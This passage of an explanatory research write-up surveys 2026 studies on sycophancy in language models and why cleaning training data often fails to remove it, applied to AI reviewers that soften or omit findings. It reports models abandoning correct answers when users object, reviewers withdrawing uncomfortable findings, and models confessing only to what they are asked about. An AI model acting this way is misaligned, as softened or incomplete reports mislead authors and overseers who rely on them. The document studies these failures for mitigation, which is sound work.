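This would be harder than admitting a wrong word count, because a judge can't look up how sure the reviewer was and would have to compare the confession with the evidence or the results of repeated runs. Barak and colleagues also found that models were less likely to confess when they failed because they were confused, so confessions are unlikely to reveal bugs that the reviewer missed. A model may also confess only to what the developer asks about, so the request would have to mention softened and omitted findings. Even then, the author would receive the softened review, because a confession doesn't fix it.

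### Why cleaning the training data may not work

Several results from 2026 suggest that a simpler plan, finding the overly tactful reviews in the training data and deleting them, could fail.

Blank and colleagues studied OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with published training data. One stage of its training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, making it more likely to write the better answer and less likely to write the worse one. In half of the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the better answer and a tiny one wrote the worse answer. The researchers then asked the trained model factual questions that it could answer correctly, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer when the user objected.

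| Training | Share of right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12% |
| The full DPO dataset | 32% |
| Only pairs that prefer the large Qwen model | 35% |
| The same pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

The data had no obvious pattern that would teach a model to give in to users. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't abandon a right answer in any of them. A judge model found that the better and worse answers agreed with users about equally often. When only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false premise, that answer was the better one in 10.6% of cases.

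The large Qwen model was 22.5 times as likely as the tiny one to abandon a right answer. Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of OLMo on different pairs of models and found that the ratio for each pair predicted much of the result. Six related training methods had similar effects, but simply imitating the better answers had less than half the effect of DPO.

Blank and colleagues used the model's activations to find the most suspicious training examples, but removing up to 60,000 of them did not reduce the sycophancy. They suggest having similarly sycophantic models write the two answers in each pair. For courtesy training, this means a developer who trains a reviewer on pairs of warm and blunt reviews should have the same model write both. Otherwise, the pairs could teach the reviewer to withdraw its findings as well as soften its wording.

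The experiments used only multiple-choice questions and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Preference training also isn't always the cause of sycophancy. In the standard training of another model, Tülu 3, DPO slightly reduced this kind of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked the results of three sycophancy tests through the training of several open models and found that most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which often had little effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) adds that people's preferences for validating answers are often strongest where agreement is appropriate. A developer therefore can't assume that fixing the preference data will be enough, or that every preference for agreement is a fault.

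Filtering can also fail at the earlier stage, when a model learns by imitating example answers. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested filtering on two habits that often appear in softened criticism: presenting both sides and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked 25,000 examples by how much each seemed to encourage a habit, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. This mostly worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples paired "valid" with words like "feelings", yet removing the top 10% didn't reduce how often the model used such wording.

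Refusing harmful requests was the only habit that filtering clearly reduced. Rosser and Lee think the model may have learned many of the other habits earlier, as part of a general assistant style that almost any training on assistant answers brings out. Even training on programming problems alone produced the habit of presenting both sides. An AI reviewer trained only on code may therefore still be diplomatic.

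Editing the training examples didn't work any better. When Rosser and Lee removed all bold formatting from them, the model used bold just as often. Deleting "might" from every review in the training data may likewise not make a model use the word less.

Replacing whole answers worked better than removing prompts in Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research update on Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers studied traits such as the model's tendency to doubt that the year is really 2026. The doubt remained after they retrained the model on 10,000 prompts with answers from a larger Gemini model. Removing the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date made almost no difference, but keeping those prompts and using answers from models without the habit largely eliminated the doubt.

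One explanation is that filtering out examples leaves the model without guidance, so it falls back on similar behaviour elsewhere in the data, while replacing them shows it what to do instead. The equivalent for error reports would be to keep the anxious author's request and replace the softened review with one that is kind and plain. However, the study did not test hedging, and the researchers are still unsure why filtering failed.

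Filtering works better when the problem has a narrow source. Rosser and Lee trained a model on equal numbers of ordinary conversations and examples of risky financial advice, which made it misbehave more generally. A judge model identified nearly all the bad examples, and removing them eliminated the misbehaviour. *Concept Influence* (2026) also reports that filtering small, specialised datasets reduced sycophancy, and that methods based on activations worked best. If a reviewer began to soften its findings after training on one new set of reviews, removing that set would be a sensible first step.

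### From questions to critiques

None of these experiments trained or steered a model and then tested its reviews of someone else's work.

| Method | Study | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hedges to confidence | Chaudhry, Eikema, Tao and their colleagues | Question answering |
| Matching tone to the task | Shi and colleagues | Knowledge, reasoning, coding, safety and empathy tests |
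| Steering | Pandey and colleagues | Choosing between two replies to a user |
| Retraining a few attention heads | *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* | Question answering, with objections from the user |
| Confessions | Barak and colleagues | Reports on the model's own answers |

Confessions are the closest to error reports, but they describe the model's own faults, so the model has no other author's feelings to consider. The question-answering tests supply the question, whereas a reviewer must also decide which problems to raise. A reviewer could therefore score well on faithfulness while leaving out uncomfortable findings.

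A model's hedges may also change meaning between tasks. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, prompted 13 models to hedge on 11 datasets. For each phrase, such as "I think", they measured how consistent a model's answers were when it used the phrase, then used that figure to predict its consistency when the phrase appeared again. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 11 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset and 26 points on other datasets. Predictions for the other 12 models were also less accurate on other datasets.

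Most models ranked their phrases from least to most confident in a fairly similar order across datasets, but this was partly because the rankings included sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the correlation between Qwen3-32B's rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27. These models hadn't received the hedging training described above, and that training might make their phrases more stable. Still, a developer who trains a reviewer to hedge on trivia should run the anxious-author test described earlier before telling overseers what the reviewer's "probably" means.
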